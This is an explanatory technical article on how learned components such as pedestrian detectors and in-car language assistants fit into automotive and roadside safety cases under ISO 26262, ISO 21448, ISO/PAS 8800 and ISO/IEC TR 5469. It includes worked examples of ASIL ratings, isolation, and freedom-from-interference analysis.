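# Machine learning in safety cases for vehicles and roadside systems

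## Safety ratings, safety cases and why learned components are hard to fit

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers in rail, nuclear power and the car industry write safety cases so that an assessor with a stated degree of independence from the developers can judge whether the argument holds. The practice developed for equipment whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance. Vehicles and roadside systems now also contain learned components, which get their behaviour from training on data. Examples include a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image and a language model that answers a driver's questions.

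Some learned components carry out a safety function. For example, cameras at a road junction may check for people on the crossing and pass the result to the signal controller. Others have no safety function but run alongside software that does, such as a voice assistant that shares a cockpit computer with the software that lights the brake warning lamp. In both cases the developers must give the assessor an explanation, and the safety rating of the function involved determines how thorough it must be.

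### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is whatever the developers can show for it, such as test logs, analyses and review records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. An invented example for the cockpit lamp fits in three lines:

- Claim: the brake warning lamp lights within one second of a loss of brake pressure, whatever the voice assistant is doing.
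- Argument: the lamp software has its own memory and its own reserved processor time, so the assistant can neither overwrite it nor delay it.
- Evidence: a timing analysis, and the log of a test in which engineers overloaded the assistant and measured the lamp's delay.

The case could still fail here even if the evidence were flawless, for instance because both programs use one memory bus that is missing from the argument. A full safety case contains many such claims, each supported by smaller ones. Engineers usually draw these claims as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram style in which goals (claims) branch through strategies (steps of argument) down to solutions (evidence).

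*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) lists what goes into a safety case for car software: the hazards, the safety goals that mitigate them, how engineers refine each goal into software requirements, and the verification and test results for the finished code. The developers must also argue that their set of hazards and requirements is complete enough. An assessor should then be able to trace a piece of software back to the hazard it guards against, but a learned component makes this difficult.

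### From hazard to rating

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which means safety from malfunctions of their electrical and electronic systems. Developers take each possible malfunction, place it in a driving situation and score the result on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give the classes:

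- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries, survival probable) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

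Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would hurt someone. It does not depend on how often the malfunction occurs.

A table in the standard converts the three scores into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. When the severity and controllability classes are both at least 1, the level depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums get the label QM, for "quality management".

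If a malfunction keeps the brake warning lamp dark after a loss of brake pressure, the developers might judge that a resulting crash would injure people severely but probably not kill them (S2), that cars spend much of their time in traffic where the driver needs the brakes (E4), and that most drivers would notice the soft pedal and still stop (C2). These scores add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. If instead the steering turns by itself at motorway speed, the scores are likely to be S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and give ASIL D. Moving one class on any of the three scales changes the sum by one point, so a judgement about drivers can affect the rating as much as a judgement about injuries. If the developers had scored the lamp failure C1 instead of C2, it would have been rated ASIL A.

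The safety goal for a hazard inherits the hazard's ASIL, and so do the requirements that engineers derive from the goal. The level determines how rigorous development must be. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces the standard's recommendations for handling software errors. For example, at ASIL A and B the standard makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy, where separate channels compute the same thing, but it recommends it at C and strongly recommends it at D.

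QM means that the function has no ASIL and that the developers' ordinary quality process is enough under ISO 26262. The function may still cause harm when it works as designed, because the rating covers only malfunctions.

### Faults, design errors and insufficient performance

ISO 26262 covers harm from both random hardware faults and systematic errors. A random hardware fault, such as a flipped memory cell or a cracked solder joint, occurs in a part that was sound when it left the factory. A systematic error is a mistake in a requirement, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Developers handle hardware faults with diagnostics and redundancy, and systematic errors with a disciplined process.

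A functional insufficiency is a design limit that can cause harm even when the system works correctly. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian in fog although all its hardware and software work as intended. ISO 26262 does not cover such insufficiencies. The scope of its draft guideline volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026), excludes "the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

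The two analyses can disagree about the same function. Abbaspour and colleagues, at the chipmaker Qualcomm, examined a hands-off driving feature that should switch on only within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which it was designed. If the learned perception software wrongly judges that the car is on such a road, the feature engages and the driver lets go of the wheel. The ISO 26262 analysis rated unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car, while the ISO 21448 analysis found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2. In the ASIL table, S2 and C2 give QM only when exposure is E1 or E2, but the ISO 21448 screening, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, uses only severity and controllability. A rare situation can therefore be rated QM under ISO 26262 and still count as a hazard under ISO 21448. The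 example does not establish how dangerous the feature is, since Abbaspour and colleagues simply assumed that the remaining risk was too high.

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 is mainly about learned components. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both to AI in series-production vehicles, applying ISO 26262 to malfunctions of the AI system and ISO 21448 to its functional insufficiencies. It treats AI uses as too varied and fast-changing for a detailed list of requirements, and concentrates on how a project team builds its own assurance argument over an AI safety lifecycle. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers AI that does not perceive the road, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

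The junction cameras fall outside it because ISO excludes the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle, though roadside engineers may use the document as a reference where their own field has no guidance. For much roadside equipment, the starting point is IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 is derived. Its second edition dates from 2010. It grades safety functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and sets a tolerable failure rate for each level. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and SIL 4 fewer than one per 100 million. There is no fixed rule for converting an ASIL into a SIL.

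The vehicle standards are under revision. The current software volume of ISO 26262 is still ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), from the second edition, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened twelve-week ballots on drafts of the next edition, including the guideline volume and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), on supporting processes. Systems already in development when the new edition appears will be exempt from it. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL named artificial intelligence among the topics the standard needs to cover and expected publication in 2027. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered the first part of a planned ISO 8800 series, on vocabulary and concepts, and a second part, on general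 requirements and the lifecycle.

### Why learned components fit badly

ISO 26262 arranges software development as a V. Engineers work down the left side, refining safety requirements into an architecture and then into small units of code, and verifying each step against the one above. They then work up the right side, testing the units, then the assembled software, then the whole against the safety requirements. This process assumes that someone can completely specify what each unit must do. Salay and Czarnecki formally define a complete specification as one that fixes exactly one output for every permitted input, and a partial specification as one that only narrows the possible outputs.

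Nobody has a complete specification of "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki offer a condition that is sufficient with high likelihood, namely that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. This leaves out a person in a wheelchair. They also offer a necessary condition, that the object is less than 8 feet tall, which many other objects also meet. Developers use examples to teach the system what lies between the two conditions. The difficulty comes from the task, not from neural networks as such. Programmers can precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and meet that requirement with lidar, radar and signal processing, but they can't do the same for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres".

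Without a specification, the training data determine what the component does. A specification covers every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many, while a training set is a finite sample. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative sample may contain few of them, and road conditions can come to differ from those in the data. Developers also cannot count training as verification, because reproducing the training examples is evidence only that the learning algorithm worked. Salay and colleagues add that retraining, even on the same data, may produce a model with a different internal structure, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

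Some traceability remains, as Salay and colleagues also point out. Developers can still trace a broad requirement such as "identify pedestrians" up to a hazard, write detailed requirements for the data, and check the collected images against them. The gap in traceability is between the data and the behaviour of the trained model.

Learned components also make mistakes when nothing has broken. ISO 26262 is based on the idea that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk from software failure to an acceptable level, without anyone having to measure an error rate. Even after the most careful development, a detector's makers know that it will make errors and can only estimate how often. Before ISO 21448 was finished, Salay and colleagues saw little new in this, because most software fails by giving a wrong output for some input, and concluded that the existing failure analysis should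 apply. Their argument holds for an error's effect on the rest of the vehicle but is less convincing for its cause. Failure analysis ordinarily leads back to a fault that someone can repair, while a missed pedestrian may have no more definite cause than a shortage of similar examples in the data.

### Which software methods carry over

Two assessments from the University of Waterloo quantified how poorly ISO 26262 fits learned components. Both are dated, since they cover the first edition, from 2011, but no later count in the same detail is in common use. In 2017, Salay and colleagues reviewed 75 software techniques in the standard and sorted the 34 that apply to individual units by whether they suit a learned component. Some carry over directly, such as fault injection, since engineers can break a network's connections or alter its weights at random and watch the effect. Others need adapting,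 such as the walk-through, in which reviewers read the implementation step by step. About 40 percent do not apply at all, typically because they concern written code; a ban on using one variable name for several purposes, for example, cannot be applied to a set of weights. The strongly recommended techniques that carried over directly were concentrated at the lower ASILs, which apply where the risk is lower.

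The 2018 assessment covers 83 methods. The eight extra ones probably reflect the standard's eight topics for coding guidelines, as the number of unit-level methods is again 34. Salay and Czarnecki asked how much verification and testing survives when developers lack either a specification or a model that people can interpret. For each ASIL *a* they computed

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where the sums run over all methods *m* of one type, C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if not, and R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Averaged over the four ASILs, the usable shares are:

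| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, uninterpretable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Testing is hardly affected when nobody can read the model, because a tester needs only inputs and expected outputs. Verification loses three quarters of its weight, because inspections and walk-throughs require a reader who understands the model. A pedestrian detector built on a deep network lacks a specification and is also unreadable, a combination the table does not cover. Its share in each column can be no higher than the lower figure there, which leaves at most about a quarter of verification and half of testing.

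These weights reflect how strongly the standard recommends each method, and nobody has shown that they match the number of faults each method catches. Losing half the methods would not necessarily halve the assurance. Salay and Czarnecki took the figures as a reason to repair the process and proposed twelve new requirements, covering areas such as data sets, model selection and training. One requires developers to consider at the outset whether ordinary programming could do the job, and to use it if so. ISO has since included its own gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning as an annex to ISO/PAS 8800.

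Both Waterloo assessments assume that each learned component is a single unit inside an architecture that people designed. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such units, and any internal structure an analyst finds in it may change when it is retrained. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage this end-to-end use of machine learning.

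## Deciding whether a learned component belongs in the safety case

If a learned component cannot affect anything safety-related, the safety case needs no argument about how well the component performs, and developers avoid most of the difficulty of specifying and verifying it. Developers therefore start by finding out what the component can affect. They check each output separately, because one network can produce both harmless and dangerous outputs.

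### Two example systems

Two invented but ordinary systems illustrate the procedure. The first is a voice assistant in a car. A microphone picks up the driver's speech, a language model interprets the request, and the assistant answers through the loudspeakers and on the central screen. It runs on the same computer as the software that lights the brake warning lamp and sounds its chime. The lamp function has an ASIL B rating and the assistant has no ASIL. The basic version plays music, reads out messages and answers general questions. The manufacturer may later let the assistant open windows, set the cruising speed or explain a warning lamp.

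The other system is a road junction with traffic signals and a pedestrian crossing. Cameras on the signal poles feed a neural network in a roadside cabinet. The network sends the signal controller three results: whether anyone is waiting to cross, whether anyone is still on the crossing, and how many vehicles are approaching. The controller, which is conventional software, holds the cars at red for a minimum time after the pedestrian signal ends and extends that time while someone is still on the crossing. A separate safety-rated monitor switches the junction to flashing amber if two conflicting streams get a green light at the same time.

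The junction may also send warnings to approaching cars. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover how the roadside network is developed, but it does cover interactions between a vehicle's AI and outside AI that can affect the vehicle's safety, even indirectly. A carmaker whose AI uses the junction's warnings therefore has to consider what happens when they are wrong.

### Following each output to its end

The procedure has four steps:

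1. List everything that leaves the component. This includes sound, screen content and network messages, and also the memory and processor time that the component takes from other software.
2. Follow each output until it ends in an actuator, a display or a person. If it goes into another program, continue with that program's outputs.
3. Ask what harm could follow if the output were wrong, late or missing.
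4. Choose a route for the output and record the reason.

In the third step, developers of a language model should consider every output the interface permits, because testing covers only a small share of what the model can produce.

A safety case should consider wrong, late and missing results separately, as the junction's "crossing occupied" result shows. If the network wrongly reports an empty crossing, the controller does not extend the red, and a slow walker may still be in the road when the cars get a green light. A late result can have the same effect. The effect of a missing result depends on the controller, which engineers can program to treat it as "occupied". A failed camera then delays traffic without exposing anyone on the crossing to moving cars. The vehicle count affects only the queues. A wrong "nobody waiting" result can put people at risk, because a pedestrian who never gets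 a green signal will sooner or later cross on red. The junction therefore needs a push button that works without the camera.

Developers easily miss paths like this one that run through a person. In a car, the path can continue past the driver, even though the driver decides what to do, because a driver can protect against a mistake only with enough information and time to notice it. A learned component can mislead the driver about the state of the car or the road, or distract the driver at a bad moment even when its information is correct.

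### Four routes

Developers can keep a learned component out of the safety case by isolating it. They show that the component cannot overwrite safety-rated software's memory, use up its processor time or send it commands, and that nobody relies on the component's outputs for safety. Because this argument does not depend on the model's accuracy, the manufacturer can replace the model without redoing the argument, as long as the boundaries around the model stay the same. Isolation does not work for a component whose output is meant to influence a safety function.

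A checker suits an output that a simple rule can test and for which a safe substitute exists. For example, ordinary software can compare a requested cruising speed with a limit. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes several such designs and warns that simple limits can be so tight that the learned component ends up copying the limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned component. A rule on the output also cannot catch a missed pedestrian, because the output "nobody there" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) recommends a run-time monitor as the safety mechanism around AI perception, up to ASIL D. This works only if the monitor can detect failures that the component itself gives no sign of.

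Redundant channels suit a quantity that the system can measure in more than one way. The junction could have a radar above the crossing as well as the cameras, and the controller could extend the red light if either detects a person. The benefit depends on the channels failing for different reasons, since two networks trained on the same pictures may miss the same pedestrian. ISO/IEC therefore suggest using different training data, labelling rules, development teams, hardware and sensors.

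The remaining option is to give the component its own safety requirements and argue that it meets them. Developers need to do this when the component does the safety-related job itself and no other part of the system can supply the answer. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, describe a case from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. The controller of an electric motor must know the angle of the rotor, which a physical sensor normally measures. To save cost and space, they used a neural network at higher speeds to estimate the sine and cosine of the angle from the motor's currents and voltages. Without the sensor, a wrong estimate directly affects the control of the motor, so the network needs a stated error tolerance and range of conditions in which that tolerance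 holds. They evaluated the design on a 6,000 rpm test motor, which is smaller than a full automotive drive.

Developers can combine routes. In the motor example, the squares of the sine and cosine must add up to 1, so a few lines of ordinary code can reject any pair of estimates whose squares don't. This check can't catch a consistent pair that describes the wrong angle, so the network needs its own requirements for that error.

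Isolation is a sensible first step because every other route requires more evidence about the model. If isolation fails for only one output, the developers can also remove or narrow that output, which is often less work than proving it safe.

### The usage levels of TR 5469

TR 5469 also contains a classification of how closely AI is involved in a safety function. Its usage levels are:

- A1: the AI is used in a safety-relevant system and can make the system function's decisions automatically.
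- A2: the AI is used in such a system but cannot make those decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
- B1 and B2: the AI is used only during development, for example as an offline tool. At B1 the resulting function can make automated decisions, and at B2 it cannot.
- C: the AI is not part of a safety function but can have an indirect impact on it. ISO/IEC's example is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act.
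- D: the AI lies outside every safety function and cannot affect one, because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

Level D corresponds to the isolation route. ISO/IEC give the example of a sandbox or a hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. The definition requires behaviour control as well as segregation. A hypervisor can stop the voice assistant from overwriting the lamp software, but it doesn't control what the assistant tells the driver about the lamp.

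The classification also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I AI under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III ISO/IEC knew of no suitable set of properties and methods when they published the report in January 2024. They expect deep learning models to fall into Class II or III. At level D, existing risk reduction concepts are enough for every class, and the model may keep learning in use. At all other levels, learning must end before the system goes into service. A large language model probably belongs in Class III, so moving it from level D to level C takes it from the least demanding level to one where the report offers no guidance for its class.

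Levels C and D can be hard to tell apart when people act on the AI's output. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks, two learned models estimate the leak rate and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate emergency shutdown, run by a conventional logic controller, closes the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. Flehmig and colleagues claim level D because the shutdown works without the AI. They add that faults in input screening or model monitoring may trigger unnecessary action but do not make the system unsafe.

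That argument holds for the shutdown equipment. However, the forecast is meant to help operators avoid needing a shutdown, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is a change in how often a safety system must act. A falsely reassuring forecast could also lead operators to delay a step they would otherwise have taken. Level C fits the wording better, unless the developers can show that the shutdown keeps the risk tolerable even when operators follow the worst forecast the models could produce.

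Usage levels reflect the AI's influence on the safety function and leave out the risk of the whole system. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by the German occupational safety commission KAN, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer objected to this feature of the draft. The published definitions still work this way, so a network that decides when to stop a slow conveyor belt and one that decides when to brake a train are both A1. Steimers and Bömer also criticised the technology classes for depending on compliance with functional safety standards, when the report was being written because those standards do not address AI.

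TR 5469 is a technical report without binding requirements, and ISO/IEC present the classification only as an example. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification in three parts. The German standards institute, DIN, lists the first part as a project in its *Artificial intelligence* entry. That part covers requirements, for use with existing functional safety standards. DIN also lists a second part with guidance. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples of application, and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft under development. Until ISO and IEC publish it, a developer who writes "usage level D" in a safety case must still supply the argument for that classification.

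### The voice assistant, output by output

Applied to the assistant, the procedure gives a different answer for each permission:

| Output | Where it ends | Possible harm | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, messages, general answers | Loudspeakers, central screen | Speech drowns out the warning chime | Isolation, with priority for the chime |
| Opening and closing windows | Window motors | A window closes on a child's arm | Checker in the window controller |
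| Cruising speed | Cruise control, then motor and brakes | The car accelerates towards slower traffic | Checker, plus confirmation by the driver |
| Explanation of a warning lamp | The driver | The driver continues with failing brakes | Replace the model's answer with fixed text |

The basic version can stay outside the safety case at level D if the developers can separate it from the lamp software. That separation has to include the loudspeakers, because an assistant with no access to the lamp software's memory can still talk over the lamp's chime. Safety-rated software therefore has to control the volume and lower the assistant's voice when a warning sounds.

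An assistant that is allowed to open a car's windows is usually allowed to close them too. The window controller has a safety function that reverses the motor when something blocks the glass, whether the command came from the switch or the assistant. The assistant changes how often that function has to act, because it may mishear a request and close a rear window that nobody is watching, whereas a person who presses the switch is usually looking at the window. If *d* is the number of times a year that a closing window in one car meets an arm or a hand, and *p* is the probability that the reversal then fails, each car causes about *d* × *p* injuries a year. Suppose that *p* is 1 in 10,000 and that the assistant raises *d* from 0.01 to 0.05. In a fleet of a million cars, injuries then rise from one a year to five, although the window controller is no less reliable. This puts the assistant at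 level C. The developers could avoid most of the added risk by letting the assistant open windows but not close them.

A spoken request to set the cruising speed directly affects the car's motion. Speech recognition can mistake "fifty" for "fifteen", and a range check can reject 15 km/h because it is below the cruise control's minimum. But the same check would accept 120 when the driver asked for 100, so the cruise control should display the new speed and wait until the driver presses a button on the steering wheel. The driver can catch the error because they know what speed they asked for and the car does nothing until they confirm it. Each request should also expire after a few seconds, because one carried out half a minute late could speed the car up on an exit ramp. If a spoken "slow down" has no effect, the brake pedal must still work as usual.

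The assistant controls no actuator when it explains a warning lamp, so a team that looks only for actuators would leave this function out of the safety case, along with music playback. In many cars, the same red lamp signals both an applied parking brake and a brake fault. If the assistant gives only the harmless meaning, the driver may carry on as if the lamp had never lit. In the earlier example, developers scored a lamp that fails to light as S2, E4 and C2, which gave ASIL B. C3 would be the more cautious score here, because a reassured driver might also dismiss a soft brake pedal that would otherwise have been a warning.

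No simple rule can check a free-form explanation, and a second language model might make the same mistake as the first, so it is easier to replace the explanation than to check it. Ordinary software can read the fault code, show a fixed, reviewed text whenever the warning lamp lights, whether or not the driver asks, and mute the assistant while the text is on the screen. The software should then keep blocking free-form answers about warning lamps until the fault has gone. This makes the assistant less helpful when the driver would welcome help, but the developers don't have to prove that a language model never misdescribes a brake fault.

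### "It is QM, so it is out"

The assistant may still belong in the safety case even though it has a QM label. Many project teams would leave it out because the label is ordinarily understood to mean, as Salay and colleagues summarised it, that the element "does not require safety management". But the label reflects only the harm from the assistant's own malfunctions, and doesn't show whether the assistant can disturb the ASIL B lamp software on the same computer. A component can also cause harm without malfunctioning, and the most detailed published example is the hands-off driving feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed.

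In one scenario, the learned perception software mistakes a road beside a motorway for the motorway, where hands-off driving is allowed. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

In their ISO 26262 analysis, Abbaspour and colleagues scored unintended activation S2, E2 and C2. These add up to 6, one point short of ASIL A, so the rating is QM. That rating relies on the driver to switch the feature on only where it is allowed, but they later point out that drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation. If so, C2 may be too favourable, and C3 would raise the rating to ASIL A. The example is therefore partly evidence of an optimistic controllability score, which a reviewer could have challenged within ISO 26262.

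Under ISO 21448, the same S2 and C2 classes required the developers to assess the remaining risk, because both are above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed, without measuring, that this risk exceeded the acceptance limit, and proposed confirming the car's position through diverse sensing (satellite positioning, cameras and radar). This redundancy makes sense because a satellite position that is off by a few metres can put a car on the wrong one of two parallel roads. They also added requirements for the learned component. For example, if its confidence that the car is within the permitted area falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

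Another of these requirements allows one false classification in ten hours of driving, or one per 1,000 km at 100 km/h. Abbaspour and colleagues mention, as an example, an acceptance target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. To meet that target, other safeguards would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 false classifications from leading to such an event. The researchers offer the list as a proof of concept, so it illustrates how a QM component can acquire demanding requirements but does not establish that these requirements would be enough.

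The ordinary practice is still defensible, because a correct QM rating comes from a hazard analysis and lets engineers concentrate on functions whose malfunctions can kill. If every media player and voice menu had to go through a full safety process, engineers would have less time for the brakes. The division of work between the two standards is also deliberate. In the hands-off case, the team found the hazard by applying ISO 21448, so a company that follows both standards would have found it too. It is a mistake, though, to treat the result of one standard's analysis as the result of both.

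A similar disagreement exists in industrial automation, where a function below SIL 1 is roughly comparable to a QM function. In the mailing-list post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, reported the view that such functions should not face heavy regulation. Kindermann replied that people put data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour", so it is reasonable to ask them for requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that the concept works. The group drafting TS 22440 was moving in that direction at its Sydney meeting that October. Requirements management and configuration management would add little in a car project, because a proper QM process already includes them.

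Abbaspour and colleagues want every AI perception component to undergo a full ISO 21448 assessment, whatever its ASIL. Their evidence is a single constructed case, which is enough to show that a QM label alone does not justify skipping the assessment but gives little indication of how often QM components are dangerous. A proportionate rule would be to trace the outputs of every learned component and fully assess only the components that can contribute to an injury. For the basic assistant, the trace might take an afternoon and end with the warning chime. An assistant that explains brake lamps in its own words would need the full assessment, despite having the same QM label.

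## Arguing that a learned component cannot disturb a safety function

Developers who want to keep a learned component out of the safety case by isolating it must show that it cannot disturb the safety-rated software around it. Safety engineers call this freedom from interference. *Freedom From Memory Interference*, by TASKING, which makes compilers for car electronics, quotes ISO 26262, which defines it as the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could violate a safety requirement. An element can be anything from a whole subsystem to a single software unit. A cascading failure occurs when a failure in one element makes another fail, such as when a voice assistant overwrites the brake status in the lamp software's memory and the lamp stays dark.

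Independence is a stronger property than freedom from interference because it also excludes common-cause failures, in which one event directly makes several elements fail. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) gives the example of a system that compares readings from two temperature sensors. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, their readings still agree and the system misses the fault. In the cockpit, a power failure that shuts off both the assistant and the lamp is a common-cause failure. It does not violate freedom from interference, because neither element made the other fail. The developers have to deal with such a power failure whether or not the car has an assistant.

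ISO 26262 lets developers divide a safety requirement between redundant elements and give each a lower ASIL if the elements are sufficiently independent. The assistant is not a backup for the lamp, so freedom from interference is enough.

Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, pointed out that one element can work correctly and still make another fail. The 2018 definition of a cascading failure leaves out this case because it still starts with a failure in the first element. This gap matters for neural networks because an assistant's language model may answer a long question correctly but generate so much memory traffic that the lamp software runs late. Developers should therefore cover everything the component can do, including its normal work.

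### The coexistence rule

When software with different ratings shares a computer, ISO 26262 requires developers either to develop all of it to the highest ASIL present or to show freedom from interference. A lower-rated element, including a QM one, keeps its rating only if developers have evidence, for each safety requirement, that it cannot interfere with any higher-rated element. Otherwise it takes the highest ASIL among the elements it might disturb. For example, if the assistant shares a chip with ASIL D steering software and the ASIL B lamp software, and developers can show that it cannot interfere with the steering software but cannot show the same for the lamp software, the assistant becomes ASIL B.

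Experts differ on whether the rule also covers elements with equal ratings. The certification company exida reads the 2011 edition as covering only effects of a lower-rated element on a higher-rated one, so two ASIL B programs could disturb each other without breaking the rule. In its *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2025), AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardises car software, asks for protection from elements with a lower or equal rating, especially where developers have divided a requirement between the elements. On either reading, the rule covers a QM assistant's effects on the lamp software, because the assistant ranks below it.

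The rule can be expensive. TASKING describes a control unit with 150 software components, of which 14 are rated ASIL B. Without evidence of freedom from interference, the other 136 would become ASIL B as well. According to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, developers typically use the highest ASIL throughout when most of the software is safety-related, and mix ratings when the safety-related share is small or when they need to include other companies' software.

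Unless its developers show freedom from interference, a neural network that shares a computer with ASIL B software would inherit ASIL B. The added requirement, which ZVEI calls "silence", is that the network must not interfere with the safety-related software. The developers would not have to prove that an assistant answers questions correctly, but they would have to apply ASIL B methods to the model, the library that runs it, the AI accelerator's driver and often a general-purpose operating system. Many of those methods do not suit a trained network, and most of the remaining software comes from suppliers who did not follow ISO 26262. For a language model, showing freedom from interference is therefore the only realistic option.

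The model's weights seldom make this argument difficult. In a simple network, the weights affect the numbers the program computes but not where it stores them or how many steps it takes. A language model's use of time and memory is less predictable because it generates its answer piece by piece, and each piece adds to both. Developers can deal with this by having other software limit the length of the answer.

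### Three classes of interference

ISO 26262 groups the faults that can spread between programs into three classes. AUTOSAR (2024) reproduces the lists and describes countermeasures:

| Class | Faults | Usual countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Corrupted content; access to another element's memory; data that change while a program is reading them; stack overflow or underflow | Memory partitions enforced by hardware |
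| Timing and execution | Blocked execution; deadlock; livelock; wrong allocation of processor time; wrong synchronisation | Time budgets and watchdogs |
| Exchange of information | Repeated, lost, late, inserted, reordered or corrupted messages; false sender or wrong address; different data for different receivers, or none for some; blocked channel | Counters, checksums, identifiers and time-outs |

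A memory protection unit in the processor guards against memory faults by blocking any write outside a program's own partition and reporting the attempt. ZVEI also describes a cheaper method that needs no such unit. The safety software stores each important value twice, the second time with every bit inverted, and compares the two copies when it reads them. This detects an accidental overwrite but does not prevent it. In some chips, the protection unit controls only the processor core that contains it. An AI accelerator that writes directly to memory bypasses that unit, so the chip needs a separate filter for the accelerator.

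Timing faults include deadlock, in which two programs wait for each other forever, and livelock, in which they keep reacting to each other without making progress. AUTOSAR's operating system protects against timing faults by limiting how long each task may run, how long it may lock a shared resource and how often it may start. It does not monitor deadlines for this purpose, because a missed deadline does not show which task caused the delay. For example, the lamp software may be late because the assistant held the processor.

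A watchdog is a timer that triggers a reaction, often a restart, unless the software keeps reporting that it is running properly. Which faults it catches depends on the check used. AUTOSAR's deadline supervision measures the time between two points in a program, but only once the program has reached the second. It doesn't detect a program that gets stuck in between, so developers also need to check that the program reports at regular intervals.

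To guard against communication faults, the sender adds a counter and a checksum to each message so that the receiver can detect when a message is missing, repeated or damaged. The developers still have to decide what the receiver does next. For the brake lamp, the cautious choice is to turn it on when valid brake messages stop arriving.

Some of these measures prevent interference and others only detect it. ZVEI accepts detection if the system can still reach a safe state in time. Software that enforces the separation must meet the highest ASIL among the elements it separates. An ASIL B lamp therefore needs a hypervisor or another separating layer developed to at least ASIL B.

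### Dependent failure analysis

Developers find out which measures they need through dependent failure analysis. It is a search for single events or causes that could defeat freedom from interference or independence, as Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* summarises it. For a learned component that shares a chip with safety software, the analysis has five steps:

1. List the shared resources. Engineers go through the chip's block diagram, the memory map and the software architecture, and note everything that both elements use. The list includes power, clocks and cooling.
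2. Postulate a fault in the use of each resource. ZVEI suggests guide words such as "too late", "too often", "not at all" and "stuck-at". The description should be precise, so "too much memory traffic" should become the level above which the safety software misses its deadline.
3. Trace the effect to a safety requirement. If the fault cannot violate one, the engineers record the reason and stop there.
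4. Assign a measure that prevents the effect or detects it in time.
5. Inject the fault. Engineers deliberately cause it in the real system and check that the measure works within the time allowed.

ZVEI illustrates the third step with a steering column lock that must engage only when the car is standing still. If the software reports a speed of zero while the car is moving, the steering could lock, so the engineers add a requirement to accept a zero only from a message that has passed its checks. If the software reports movement while the car is parked, the lock stays open, which is inconvenient but safe and needs no safety measure.

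The analysis does not assign probabilities to software faults, because they are systematic. Under ZVEI's rule, the developers must add a measure against any software fault that can violate a safety requirement, however unlikely the fault seems.

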